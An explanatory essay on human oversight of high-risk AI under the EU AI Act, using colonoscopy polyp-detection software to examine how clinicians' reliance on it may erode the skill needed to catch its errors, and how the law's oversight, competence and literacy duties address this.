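# Human oversight of high-risk AI systems and the risk of operator deskilling

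## High-risk AI, the people who oversee it, and the worry about lost skill

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system in use and step in when it goes wrong. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets common rules for AI across the Union, requires this oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including most medical devices that contain AI. Deskilling is the loss of an existing skill through reliance on automation. It matters for oversight because the person who checks a system's work often needs the same skill that the system has taken over. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), an article in *Nature*, reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. These figures measure worry, which may be mistaken, rather than actual loss of skill.

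### The colonoscopy case

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a thin, flexible tube with a camera through the rectum and along the whole large intestine. The doctor looks for polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining, and especially for adenomas, the polyps that can become cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the live video and marks suspected polyps on the screen. GI Genius was the first such device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised. It marks a suspicious patch with a green square and plays a short, quiet sound, according to the FDA's *Medical device aids clinicians in detecting potential irregularities during colon cancer screening*. The software does not diagnose or recommend treatment. The doctor decides whether the patch contains a lesion and what to do about it.

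Suppose the camera passes a flat adenoma and the software fails to mark it. The error does the patient no harm if the doctor notices the adenoma and removes it, but if the doctor misses it too, it may go undiscovered for years. The doctor is the safeguard in law as well as in practice. EU law will require that someone be able to notice a high-risk system's errors and override them, and the FDA (2026) cleared the current version of GI Genius as a device "not intended to replace clinical decision making".

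The US FDA's order classifying this type of device, published in the Federal Register (2023), lists user overreliance as a cause of both missed lesions and false alarms. It requires a usability assessment and a label that warns against overreliance. Both measures concern how a doctor uses the device on a given day, and the order has no provision on what happens to the doctor's own skill at spotting lesions after years of use. Silva (2025), in *First global consensus sets rules for AI in endoscopy*, reported a warning from the World Endoscopy Organization that clinicians may face new legal risks as these tools enter routine care without clear standards.

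### How well the software and the doctor detect

How often the doctor has to act as the safeguard depends on the software's sensitivity, the share of real lesions it marks. The FDA reports a sensitivity of 88.07% for GI Genius, so in testing the software left about 12 of every 100 lesions unmarked.

A false alarm is the opposite mistake, a mark where there is no lesion. Bubbles, stool and folds in the bowel wall all trigger false alarms. The same FDA summary reports 97 per patient that lasted under half a second and 10 that lasted longer. Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, found studies reporting 26 or 27 per procedure and others reporting fewer than one. The counts differ largely because some researchers include every flash and others ignore the brief ones.

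Developers can trade one kind of error against the other. The software gives each image a probability that it shows a polyp, and the developer chooses how high that probability must be before a mark appears. In one system that Hsieh and colleagues describe, a threshold of 10% gave a sensitivity of 94% and false marks on 7.8% of video frames. Raising the threshold to 30% cut the false marks to 2.7% of frames, but sensitivity fell to 88%. A quieter screen therefore leaves more for the doctor to catch. A noisy one has costs as well. When Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, compared two products, doctors using the one with fewer false alarms found adenomas in 50.4% of patients, against 43.4% with the noisier product and 44.3% with no software at all. (The two products may of course differ in other ways too.)

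Those last percentages are adenoma detection rates (ADRs), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds one adenoma and misses a second therefore scores the same as a doctor who finds both. The measure is crude, but *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a 1% improvement in ADR is associated with a 3% fall in interval cancers, the cancers that appear in the years after an apparently clear colonoscopy. The paper also cites a review that found that colonoscopies miss about 26% of adenomas.

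Computer-aided detection (CADe) software generally helps doctors find more adenomas. Pooling 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients, Shinozaki and colleagues estimated that GI Genius multiplies the adenoma detection rate by 1.15, and some rival products did a little better. The gain seems to shrink where doctors are already good at finding adenomas. In a trial of 1,356 people in such settings, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues found that detection was no worse with CADe than without it, and that it rose significantly only in one exploratory subgroup (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, 2026).

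All these trials measure what the doctor and the software achieve together. Measuring how well the doctor would do alone requires switching the software off. A hospital that runs CADe in every procedure will know its assisted ADR but not its unassisted ADR.

### Provider, deployer and overseer

The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two routes by which a system can be classed as high-risk under the AI Act. The first is based on the system's use, and Annex III lists the relevant fields, such as employment, education and migration. The second is based on the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. AI that is a product under those laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Medical software usually takes this second route. *The AI Act*, an article on the duties of healthcare organisations,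 explains that most software devices need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude components meant only for convenience or user assistance. That change should matter little for CADe, which is a medical device in its own right, and the law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that medical devices with AI remain subject to the high-risk rules.

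The Act divides duties among several parties, including providers and deployers. According to the Act's original definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. For a medical device, the provider is normally the manufacturer, and the Finnish medicines agency Fimea tells companies to treat the two terms as equivalent. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority in a professional activity. In the colonoscopy case, the deployer is the hospital, but the definition also covers individuals, such as a doctor in private practice.

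The overseer is the person who watches the system, interprets its output and overrides it if necessary. Here, that is the doctor holding the endoscope. Article 3 of the AI Act originally defined 68 terms, none of them for this person. Engineers and psychologists have long used "operator" for the human at the controls, but the Act uses it as a collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The phrase "operator deskilling" uses the older meaning, and "overseer" avoids confusion between the two.

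### Approving, watching and supervising

Overseers do different work depending on how closely they are involved in individual decisions. Some approve each output before it takes effect, like a radiologist who reads and corrects an AI-drafted report before signing it. Others monitor a system that runs by itself and intervene only when something looks wrong, as operators do in the control room of a chemical plant. Still others supervise at the level of the institution, reviewing a month's error rates or patterns of complaints rather than single cases.

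Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight a little differently. Their real-time layer includes both approving and watching. They split institutional work into a systemic layer, where developers or safety officers look for trends and retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance layer, where officials enforce rules and contracts. They also treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill at once. For example, a radiologist who uses an AI tool to make a diagnosis also oversees the tool when correcting its mistakes.

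The distinction between approving and watching still matters, because a colonoscopy involves both and they catch different errors. When a green square appears, the doctor approves or dismisses it, so every false alarm is brought to the doctor's attention. A missed adenoma produces no square, and the doctor can find it only by searching the bowel wall as if the software were not there. Supervision by the hospital will not help that patient either, because laboratories examine only the polyps that doctors remove, and a falling detection rate shows up only after many patients have gone home.

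### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the general problem decades before CADe existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the rest, which tends to be the abnormal and the unforeseen. The operator's remaining jobs are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

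Operators who take over from an automated system need skills they no longer practice while it runs. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills like this deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal.

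Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge points out that the more often people use what they know, the more easily they recall it, and that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. Classroom teaching does not replace it. Operators also need time to build a sense of what the plant is currently doing. On manual plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Someone who has to step in suddenly has not had that time.

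Bainbridge thought it no easier for the operator just to watch the system and call for help. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis a human should reject them.

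Her remark about generations may be the most important for medicine. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the early 1980s, and she wrote that there was some concern that these plants relied on skills later operators could not be expected to have. Doctors who learned colonoscopy before CADe are in the same position as those former manual operators. Doctors who train with the software on may never acquire the skill at all, a different failure called never-skilling.

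Her paper is a short analysis that draws on other people's experiments and reports none of its own. The work of a plant operator watching a steady dial also differs from that of a doctor steering an endoscope, who stays active throughout, handling the instrument, inspecting the bowel wall and removing polyps. CADe takes over only part of one task, the search for polyps, but it does so quickly. The FDA's original review of the device, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes on its *GI Genius* page, describes a test in which the software marked polyps on average 1.27 seconds before expert endoscopists noticed them. It has to be quick, since a mark that came after the doctor had seen the polyp would be useless. But this means that for most of the polyps the software can find, the doctor's own search ends before it can succeed. Only measurement can settle whether doctors lose enough practice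 this way for it to matter.

### The argument in four premises

Put together with the law, Bainbridge's reasoning yields an argument against relying on human oversight as the AI Act conceives it:

1. The law relies on an overseer who can detect the system's errors.
2. Detecting those errors requires skill that is independent of the system.
3. Using the system erodes that skill.
4. The legal duties neither measure the erosion nor prevent it.

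Oversight can therefore comply with the law even when the person formally in charge no longer catches or corrects errors.

The first and fourth premises are claims about law, so testing them means reading the duties closely, including those that come from medical device law. The second and third are claims about people, and either can fail without the other. Some errors may be so obvious that a person with modest skill would notice them, in which case the loss of skill would be real but fairly harmless. Or the software may miss the same adenomas that doctors have always missed, in which case even a doctor at peak skill would be a weak safeguard. The third premise also requires a decline that is not just measurable but large enough, and in the right part of the skill, to change what the doctor catches.

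Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough, is a separate problem from deskilling. A doctor who has lost no skill can still trust a screen that flags nothing too much on a busy afternoon. A better display or a slower schedule might help with that, but neither would restore lost skill.

A doctor could lose some unassisted skill and still find more with the software on than before. In the trial behind the first authorisation of GI Genius, the FDA reported, doctors found adenomas or cancers in 55.1% of patients examined with the device and 42.0% of those examined without it. The argument therefore does not imply that patients would be better off without the software. It concerns the lesions that the software leaves unmarked and the days when it is switched off or broken, because the legal requirement for human oversight is meant for those cases.

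## What EU law requires of human oversight

The argument's first premise is that the law relies on an overseer who can detect a system's errors. This premise is based mainly on Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. Article 14 governs how the provider builds the system, and Article 26 governs whom the deployer assigns to oversee it. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 changed several neighbouring provisions but not these two.

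### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires high-risk systems to be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. This general duty concerns the design of the product rather than the performance of the person. The word "effectively" means that a person's mere presence is not enough, but the Act does not define it.

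Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and applies "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Article 9 of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. They must then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and supply information and, where appropriate, training. The first premise therefore holds, with the qualification that the law relies on the overseer to deal with the errors that remain despite good design. With CADe, those errors include lesions that the software fails to mark.

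Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the product, such as a control that hides the marks on the screen. It can also identify a measure in advance for the deployer to carry out, such as an instruction that the doctor must inspect the whole bowel wall whether or not marks appear. The provider may use either type or both.

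The Act does not prescribe how closely a person must be involved. In non-binding guidance, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect, and it is wary of review that comes only afterwards. In its example of a smart insulin pump, the software proposes a dose and a doctor confirms or adjusts it before the patient refills the pump. CADe fits this pattern only in part, because when the software misses an adenoma, the doctor has no output to validate.

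Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do. The right-hand column shows what each might mean in a colonoscopy.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | A doctor using CADe |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | Knows roughly how many lesions the software misses and of what kind; notices if the marks lag behind the video |
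| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output (automation bias) | Keeps searching when the screen shows no mark |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Treats a green square as a possible polyp, not as a diagnosis |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Dismisses a false alarm, removes an unmarked polyp, or works with the software off |
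| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switches the marks off and continues with the plain video |

These abilities require very different amounts of skill. Almost anyone can press a stop button. Detecting errors under point (a) can be easy or hard, depending on the error. A frozen display is obvious, but only a doctor who can find a flat adenoma independently will know that the software has missed it. A doctor who has not noticed the error has no reason to use the power to override in point (d).

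Point (b) requires awareness of automation bias, but whether awareness reduces the bias is an empirical question. The paragraph as a whole only requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled" to do what the list describes, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider can meet that standard with a clear display and a good manual, even if a particular doctor never learns to use them well.

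This makes compliance hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. An inspector can confirm that an off switch works, but would have to study doctors to find out whether they stay alert to their own over-reliance on the system. The paper adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, among others, already enforce similar but less specific requirements for human involvement in automated decisions.

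Paragraph 5 is much more concrete, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a public place against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The Act has no comparable rule for medical devices, so one doctor is enough and the log does not have to name that doctor.

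### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The Act defines none of these terms. Authority presumably means that a doctor, for example, can disregard the software without asking a manager first, and support presumably means that the doctor's schedule leaves enough time to do so. Because the Act lists competence and training separately, a certificate of attendance should not be enough to prove competence.

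As the deployer, the hospital must also follow the provider's instructions for using the system and monitor how it operates. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, which includes serious harm to a person's health, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. All of this monitoring is of the system, so a hospital could comply fully without collecting any information about its doctors.

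Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A hospital can therefore decide who oversees CADe, how many procedures to schedule and whether to run some of them with the software off. The same paragraph preserves deployers' other duties under EU and national law, so the AI Act does not displace what those laws already require of doctors and hospitals.

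Two further duties do not cover medical devices because they apply only to the uses listed in Annex III. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe in that assessment how they will implement human oversight. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a system makes or assists in decisions about them. A public authority that uses AI to assess benefit claims will therefore have to describe its oversight arrangements in writing, but Article 27 does not require this of a hospital that uses CADe.

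### Instructions for use

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy or create risks, and the oversight measures under Article 14. Article 26 requires deployers to follow these instructions, so a hospital that deploys the system must carry out any oversight measure the provider includes in them.

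That gives the manufacturer considerable influence over how oversight works in practice. If the instructions for a CADe product required each doctor to perform a certain number of colonoscopies a year with the software off, the hospital would have to arrange it. But Article 13 doesn't require manufacturers to include such an instruction, and they have little commercial reason to do so.

Article 13 requires instructions that describe any maintenance the system needs, including software updates, and how often to carry it out. Article 15 requires the system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The Act has no equivalent of either provision for the overseer.

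### AI literacy after the Omnibus

Article 4, on AI literacy, is the only duty to staff discussed here that already applies. It has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The original version required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and added that providers and deployers need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

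The amendment weakens the AI literacy duty, but even the original wording did not clearly require a hospital to protect its doctors from deskilling. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to appreciate its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A doctor could understand false alarms, training data and automation bias and still be poor at finding flat adenomas.

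### Fines and complaints

Providers that breach their duties, which include compliance with Article 14, face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the Act's original penalty provisions (Springlex, *Article 99 Penalties*). Agent Liability EU, a website on the Act's enforcement, puts deployers' breaches of Article 26 in the same tier. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Article 4 has no tier of its own, and member states set the penalties for breaching it, according to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act*.

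Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to think that a company or hospital has broken the Act may also complain to the national market surveillance authority. A patient whose doctor missed a cancer could do this, but the miss alone would not show that the doctor lacked the necessary competence, because highly skilled doctors miss adenomas too.

### Which devices count, and from when

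Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are themselves devices, such as CADe, and those that are safety components, such as the AI application in robot-assisted surgery mentioned in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. CADe is high-risk if its class under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires assessment by a notified body, and most software devices are in such classes. Because this depends on device law, a reform that let manufacturers certify more software themselves would also take that software out of the high-risk category.

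Under the amended Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Articles 13, 14 and 26 have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as CADe. Older guides still give August 2026 and August 2027. The Omnibus replaced those dates when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, just before the first of them.

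Article 111 generally exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless someone substantially modifies them, as the compliance website SAIG explains. A private hospital that installs CADe in 2027 might therefore use it for years without coming under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. That deadline may cover some public hospitals.

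The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some of the provider's duties, including those in Article 14, where device law already gives equivalent protection.

### Guidelines and a standard, both still in draft

The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The consultation was to close on 23 June, but the Commission extended it to 23 July, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. Only the draft appears to be public so far.

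Even the final version of the guidelines will do little to settle what effective oversight means. They cover whether a system is high-risk, and the European Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. The Commission also notes in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

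The harmonised standard on human oversight that European standards bodies are writing, EN 18229-3, is more relevant. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a public enquiry until 7 October 2026. The draft is not final, but the last stage may be short. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the AI standards can skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry is positive, in which case the drafters will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version.

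The table of contents that DIN published gives manufacturers some idea of what to expect. The draft covers continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review as oversight measures. It has clauses on overload, the time available to react, training material and testing for automation bias. Another clause covers the "review of oversight assignments", which could matter for deskilling. No heading mentions unassisted performance or maintaining skills, and the only heading on reviewers' competency is in the part on biometric identification.

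Under an earlier plan, the German engineering association VDE expected the standard to go a little further and cover the competency requirements for overseers that manufacturers should put in their instructions for use. If the final text does that, Article 26 will require hospitals to follow the manufacturer's competency requirements. The standard itself will address hospitals less, since BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* names as its primary audience organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

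### A hospital buys CADe

Suppose a manufacturer launches a new CADe product in September 2028, after the duties for devices begin, and a private hospital with eight endoscopists buys it.

The manufacturer starts with risk management and has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks. For CADe, these would include missed lesions, distracting false alarms and doctors who search less carefully because the software is on. The manufacturer must also test the product against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand. It then designs the interface, which should sensibly make marks easy to see without hiding the bowel wall, show whether the software is running, and let the doctor switch the marks off at once. The safe state is the ordinary endoscope video.

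The product must also record events automatically. Article 12 requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying the system's risks, monitoring it after sale and monitoring its operation. A log could show when marks appeared and when someone turned the software off, but not an adenoma that both the software and the doctor missed.

The manufacturer then writes the instructions for use, which state the sensitivity it measured, the kinds of lesion on which the software does worse, and the oversight measures the hospital should carry out. It can combine the AI Act's technical documentation with the file it already needs under device law, and must keep this documentation for ten years. After the conformity assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

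In its guide, AESIA suggests a feature that goes beyond the Act's wording, a "forced error" mode that the provider may include. It produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment so that the deployer can see whether staff catch them. In the insulin-pump example, the software proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise the error and enter the correct dose. A CADe version might play recorded colonoscopies with the marks removed from some known polyps. This would come close to testing whether doctors can spot polyps the software misses, though a doctor who knows it is a test may search harder than usual.

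Before the first procedure, the hospital must decide who will oversee the software. The obvious choice is the endoscopist performing each procedure. The hospital needs good reason to believe that all eight endoscopists have the necessary competence and training, and it must make clear that they may overrule the software or turn it off. It must also provide support, such as a technician to call when the display fails and appointments long enough for a full search. As an employer, it must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system. The literacy measures under Article 4 should already be in place.

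Once CADe is running, the hospital must follow the instructions, monitor the system and report problems. It must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum looks short for colonoscopy, because a cancer that follows a missed adenoma may not appear for years. If the hospital changes the detection threshold, it could legally become the provider and take on the manufacturer's duties, provided that the manufacturer's assessment had not foreseen the change and the change affects the product's compliance.

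The Act requires little paperwork from the hospital about oversight. Article 26 requires it to keep logs and report incidents, but not to write an oversight plan for a device like CADe. AESIA recommends that deployers also document how they govern the system and how much autonomy they give it. A prudent hospital would also record who oversees the software, what training they have had and why it considers them competent, since it must cooperate with the authorities if they investigate.

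Three years later, all eight doctors might have done every colonoscopy with the software on. The hospital could show their training records and their assisted adenoma detection rates, but the AI Act does not expressly require the hospital to find out how well any of them would do without the software.

### Competence without a test

The Act requires overseers to be competent and trained, but it sets no test of unassisted performance, no minimum amount of practice without the system and no date for reassessment. Its risk-management rules do not clearly require any of these either. A manufacturer might have to treat deskilling as a reasonably foreseeable risk of normal use, but Article 9 covers only risks that can reasonably be mitigated through design, development or adequate technical information. A warning in the manual could count as mitigation, while regular practice without the software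 is largely up to the hospital.

There is a good argument that the duty of competence already includes keeping that competence up. Article 26 requires overseers who "have" the necessary competence, and a doctor who has lost it no longer meets that requirement. Article 14 supports this reading, because it requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively throughout the period of use. The insulin-pump example in AESIA's guide also supports it, since it includes a plan for training and "continuous evaluation" to ensure that medical staff can supervise the system and manage its health risks.

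When legislators amended Article 4, they left the competence requirement in Article 26 unchanged, which suggests that they did not mean to weaken it. Under the amended Article 4, employers need not guarantee any particular level of AI literacy, but this limits only the literacy duty.

It is less clear what the doctor must be competent to do. On a narrow view, the doctor need only operate CADe according to the instructions, interpret its marks and know its limits. On a broader view, the doctor must also be able to find the polyps the software misses. The broader view fits the purpose of Article 14 better, because a doctor who cannot find those polyps cannot reduce the risk they pose. AESIA also seems to favour it, since it wants overseers to be properly trained in the underlying work as well as in the software. No court has ruled on the point, and none is likely to before the duties apply.

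If the broader view is right, the fourth premise needs rewording, because the Act would address deskilling by forbidding a hospital from leaving oversight to a doctor who has lost the necessary skill. But it would still not specify how or when the hospital should check for that loss. A hospital that always runs CADe could therefore breach Article 26 without knowing it.

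## What makes oversight effective rather than nominal

The AI Act requires effective oversight without defining it, so a hospital assessing its doctors' oversight needs a definition from elsewhere. Under a workable definition, oversight is effective if the overseer can detect the system's errors and change the outcome, and does so often enough to reduce risk. If either condition is not met, the oversight is nominal, meaning that someone is formally in charge but the errors still get through.

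The reduction in risk has to be net of the overseers' own mistakes. A reviewer who corrects five wrong outputs and overturns six right ones has real influence over the system, but patients would have done better without the review if the mistakes are equally serious. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones unchanged so reliably that person and system together do better than either would alone.

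Deskilling most threatens error detection, such as when a doctor finds an adenoma that computer-aided detection (CADe) software left unmarked. It is less of a threat to handover, such as when a doctor switches off a frozen CADe display and carries on without it.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Counting harms shows whether oversight works but not why it fails. For that, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions. They take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if all four hold:

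1. Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
2. Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
3. Self-control: the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
4. Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

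An overseer does not gain causal power from what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does. An unattractive option, such as halting an entire production line, can still be real. Epistemic access does not have to be perfect. The design of the job can destroy self-control, for example if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Intentions also matter, since a racist who reviews university admissions could use causal power, epistemic access and self-control to mark down applicants of colour.

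Effectiveness is a matter of degree. An overseer counts as effective if they are effective enough for the setting, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. In colonoscopy, the standard cannot be perfection, because doctors missed many adenomas long before computer-aided detection (CADe) existed.

The first three conditions together match a common philosophical account of moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible for reducing the risk and also wants to reduce it. It also follows that a person who could not have known about an error cannot fairly be blamed for missing it, which matters when hospitals or courts blame clinicians for a system's errors. People's sense of their own responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful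 choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding concerns how overseers feel and does not show how well they perform.

Competence, which the AI Act requires of deployers' staff, is not one of the conditions Sterz and colleagues list, but they say it makes those conditions easier to meet. A competent overseer is more likely to gain and keep epistemic access, for example. In the case they give, doctors with substantial expertise in a disease will know better than others when a system has misdiagnosed it.

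The abilities listed in Article 14(4) cover the first three conditions reasonably well, but the Act barely addresses intentions. That gap could matter when one person is both user and overseer. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose duty to invite the best candidates may conflict with the duty to guard against unfairness. An endoscopist with a full list of patients faces a milder conflict, since a slower search delays everyone else. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers cannot prevent bad intentions, but that satisfying and motivating work may make good ones more likely.

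### Meaningful human control

An older account of the same problem comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and governments wanted such weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because the person may only press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

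Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. A system can give correct answers without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by looking for snow in the background, so a husky in the snow would have fooled it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* distinguishes tracking from control in classic engineering, which concerns the causal link between a controller and a machine.

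Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them to account for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience with it. Then nobody meets both requirements, and there is a gap in responsibility.

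Tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions, whereas the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues apply to the individual overseer. The person who satisfies tracing can be a designer who is absent when the system runs, so CADe from a careful manufacturer might count as being under meaningful human control even if the endoscopist could no longer find a flat adenoma without it. The conditions on the individual are more useful for interpreting Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. Meaningful human control is also a less settled legal idea, which *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes as relatively vague and contested.

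The tracing condition does take earlier decisions into account, though. Philosophers use the example of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. By the same reasoning, a hospital that knew its doctors were losing a skill and did nothing could be responsible for a missed cancer that the doctor on duty could no longer detect.

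Gaube and colleagues' framework stays closer to the overseer's work. It divides the knowledge an overseer needs into three stages: the information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. Successful intervention then depends on the overseer's capability, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and on whether the intervention is feasible given its cost and the time left.

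The division helps show where deskilling affects oversight. When CADe leaves a flat adenoma unmarked, the doctor still has the information, because the lesion is on the video. A deskilled doctor may not notice the lesion, or may notice it but mistake it for a fold in the bowel wall.

### Four hard cases

The conditions are easier to judge when applied to overseers who look adequate on paper.

| Overseer | Condition that fails | Part played by deskilling |
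|---|---|---|
| Has five seconds for each case | Epistemic access, and sometimes causal power | Probably makes it worse |
| Is an expert but may not override | Causal power | None |
| May override but cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones | Epistemic access | Can be the cause |
| Always agrees, because the system is always right | None at first; later perhaps epistemic access and self-control | Little use of independent judgement, so skill may fade |

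An overseer who has five seconds to check a report can notice that it belongs to the wrong patient, but probably can't find a subtle error in it, even with every skill the job needs. If the chance to override also expires after five seconds, the overseer may lack the causal power to intervene as well. The obvious remedy is to allow more time, although skill still matters because an expert can often see at a glance what a less practised colleague has to work out.

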